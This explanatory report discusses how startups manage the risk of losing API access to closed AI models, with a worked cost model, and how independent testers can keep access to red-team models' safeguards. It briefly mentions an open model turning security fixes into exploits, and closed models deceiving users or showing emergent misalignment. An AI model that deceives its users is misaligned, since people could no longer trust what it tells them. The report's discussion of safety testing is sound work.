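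Startups are limited mainly by their bargaining power. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts for partners as large as SpaceX, partly to make sure they comply with its terms. A five-person company will usually have to accept the standard contract.

### When a second supplier pays for itself

Let *R* be a startup's monthly revenue, *s* the share of it that depends on one model, *c* the yearly chance of a cutoff, and *m* the number of months the startup needs to recover. Its expected yearly loss is

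*c* × *s* × *m* × *R*.

Keeping a second supplier ready shortens the disruption if a startup loses API access. It pays for itself if it reduces the expected yearly loss by more than the yearly cost of testing, engineering and keeping the account active.

In this invented example, a startup earns $500,000 a month and estimates a 10% chance of a cutoff each year. It would need three months to recover without preparation, or half a month with a tested second supplier. Maintaining this backup costs $60,000 a year. The table assumes for now that a model's share of traffic equals its share of revenue.

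| | Model carries 5% of traffic | Model carries 60% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one cutoff, unprepared | $75,000 | $900,000 |
| Loss from one cutoff, prepared | $12,500 | $150,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, unprepared | $7,500 | $90,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, prepared | $1,250 | $15,000 |
| Expected yearly saving | $6,250 | $75,000 |
| Saving minus the $60,000 cost | −$53,750 | +$15,000 |

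If 5% of a startup's revenue depends on the model, preparing for a cutoff makes financial sense only if a cutoff is almost certain. If 60% does, preparing pays off when the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 8%. At a 10% yearly chance, at least 48% of revenue has to depend on the model for preparing to pay off.

The result at 60% could easily reverse, because the table counts lost revenue but not the API fees a startup stops paying when it loses access. If those fees normally take 30% of revenue, the saving falls to $52,500, which is less than the cost. However, an average doesn't show the risk of bankruptcy. A startup with $600,000 in the bank might not survive a $900,000 loss, so it could sensibly pay for protection that loses money on average, as people do when they insure a house.

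Traffic can also be a poor guide to revenue. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic handled 26% of tokens but received 61% of spending. Similarly, a model that answers 5% of requests may be the reason that 15% of customers subscribe. Even then, the expected saving from a backup would be only $18,750. So if Truell's figure of 5% was roughly right, Cursor could reasonably have done without a special backup for OpenAI's models.

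The chance of a cutoff is the least certain number, because nobody knows how many startups have lost access. It also varies with circumstances, and a startup in talks to sell itself to a rival lab should assume far more than 10%.

### Which protections work for a tester

For a startup that tests closed models, results about GPT can't replace results about Claude, so a second supplier doesn't shorten *m*, and the expected saving on that part of the business is zero.

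| Protection | What it does for a startup that tests closed models |
|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Lets it continue its reports on other labs' models |
| Cloud provider | Gives it the same model for ordinary tests, but not raw reasoning, relaxed safeguards or unreleased versions |
| Users' own keys | Lets clients run its software on their own applications |
| Open-weight models | Helps it develop methods, but can't replace results about a closed model |
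| Its own model | Can't replace results about a closed model |
| Negotiated terms | Can give it written permission to attack safeguards, longer notice and the right to publish |

The whole list still works for any product the tester sells on the side.

A startup that tests AI models can also reduce the damage from a cutoff by running its full set of tests as soon as a model comes out and saving every answer. If it later loses access, it will still have those results, but it won't be able to run follow-up tests.

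### Access lent by deployers

A deployer is a company that runs a lab's model in its own application, such as a bank with a chatbot. The deployer can let a startup test that application through the deployer's account, so the startup doesn't need its own. The deployer also has a good reason to want the work done.

When a startup tests a bank's chatbot, the results describe the model combined with the bank's instructions and filters. If an attack fails, the startup may not know whether the model resisted it or the bank's filter blocked it. If the startup has 20 such clients using the same model, and the same attack works on all 20 applications, the fault probably lies in the model. But the startup can publish this finding only if its contracts let it combine results from different clients.

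The bank also risks having its whole account suspended for attacking the model's safeguards. A cautious bank will therefore ask for the lab's permission first, which again gives the lab influence over the test.

### What open-weight models can show about closed ones

Researchers can study open-weight models without anyone's permission, and others can repeat the work for as long as they keep the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

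If an open model that is six or seven months behind in cybersecurity can do this, the strongest closed models could very probably do it without their safeguards. Labs can't prevent outsiders from using open models to establish a minimum for what closed models can do.

The GLM result can't show whether Fable's classifiers would have blocked the same requests, because GLM doesn't include them. It also can't show how often a closed model deceives its users, because that depends on how its lab trained it. A tester who had only open models would have discovered emergent misalignment but underestimated how strong it was in GPT-4o.

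### Pooled and public access

Testers could also buy access together. Suppose 20 startups wanted to run the earlier 250,000-request evaluation on ten models four times a year. At $11,000 a run, this would cost $440,000 a year, or $22,000 for each startup if they split the bill and shared the results. A lab that closed their shared account would also offend 20 companies instead of one.

Sharing also means that one careless member could get everyone suspended. The pool would have to vet its members and keep their accounts separate. It would also need the lab's permission to attack safeguards, which is usually harder to get than funding.

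A public body could negotiate from a stronger position, as the US government did when OpenAI gave it better protection against suspension. If a public testing program got similar terms and extended them to approved startups, a lab would find it much harder to cut off a critic. The startups would then depend on the government, which has its own reasons to delay or suppress a report. A program run by several countries, or by an independent foundation with public money, would reduce that risk.

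### A legal right to test

Lawmakers could instead require labs to accept qualified testers. The proposals in Congress focus on audits and government evaluations, and labs invite the evaluators who work inside them. A startup that tests models on its own initiative would need different rights, such as the right to buy ordinary API access for testing, to receive notice and reasons before any cutoff, and to appeal to someone outside the lab.

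Labs could fairly object that attackers would pose as testers. Registration, identity checks and limits on what testers may publish about dangerous methods would address much of that objection, but they would also cost money, which favors established companies over new ones.

The right would have to cover commercial testers explicitly, unlike the EU's right to social media data. Appeals would also have to be quick. Anthropic can retire a model on 60 days' notice, so a startup that waited three months for a decision might win access to a model that was no longer available.
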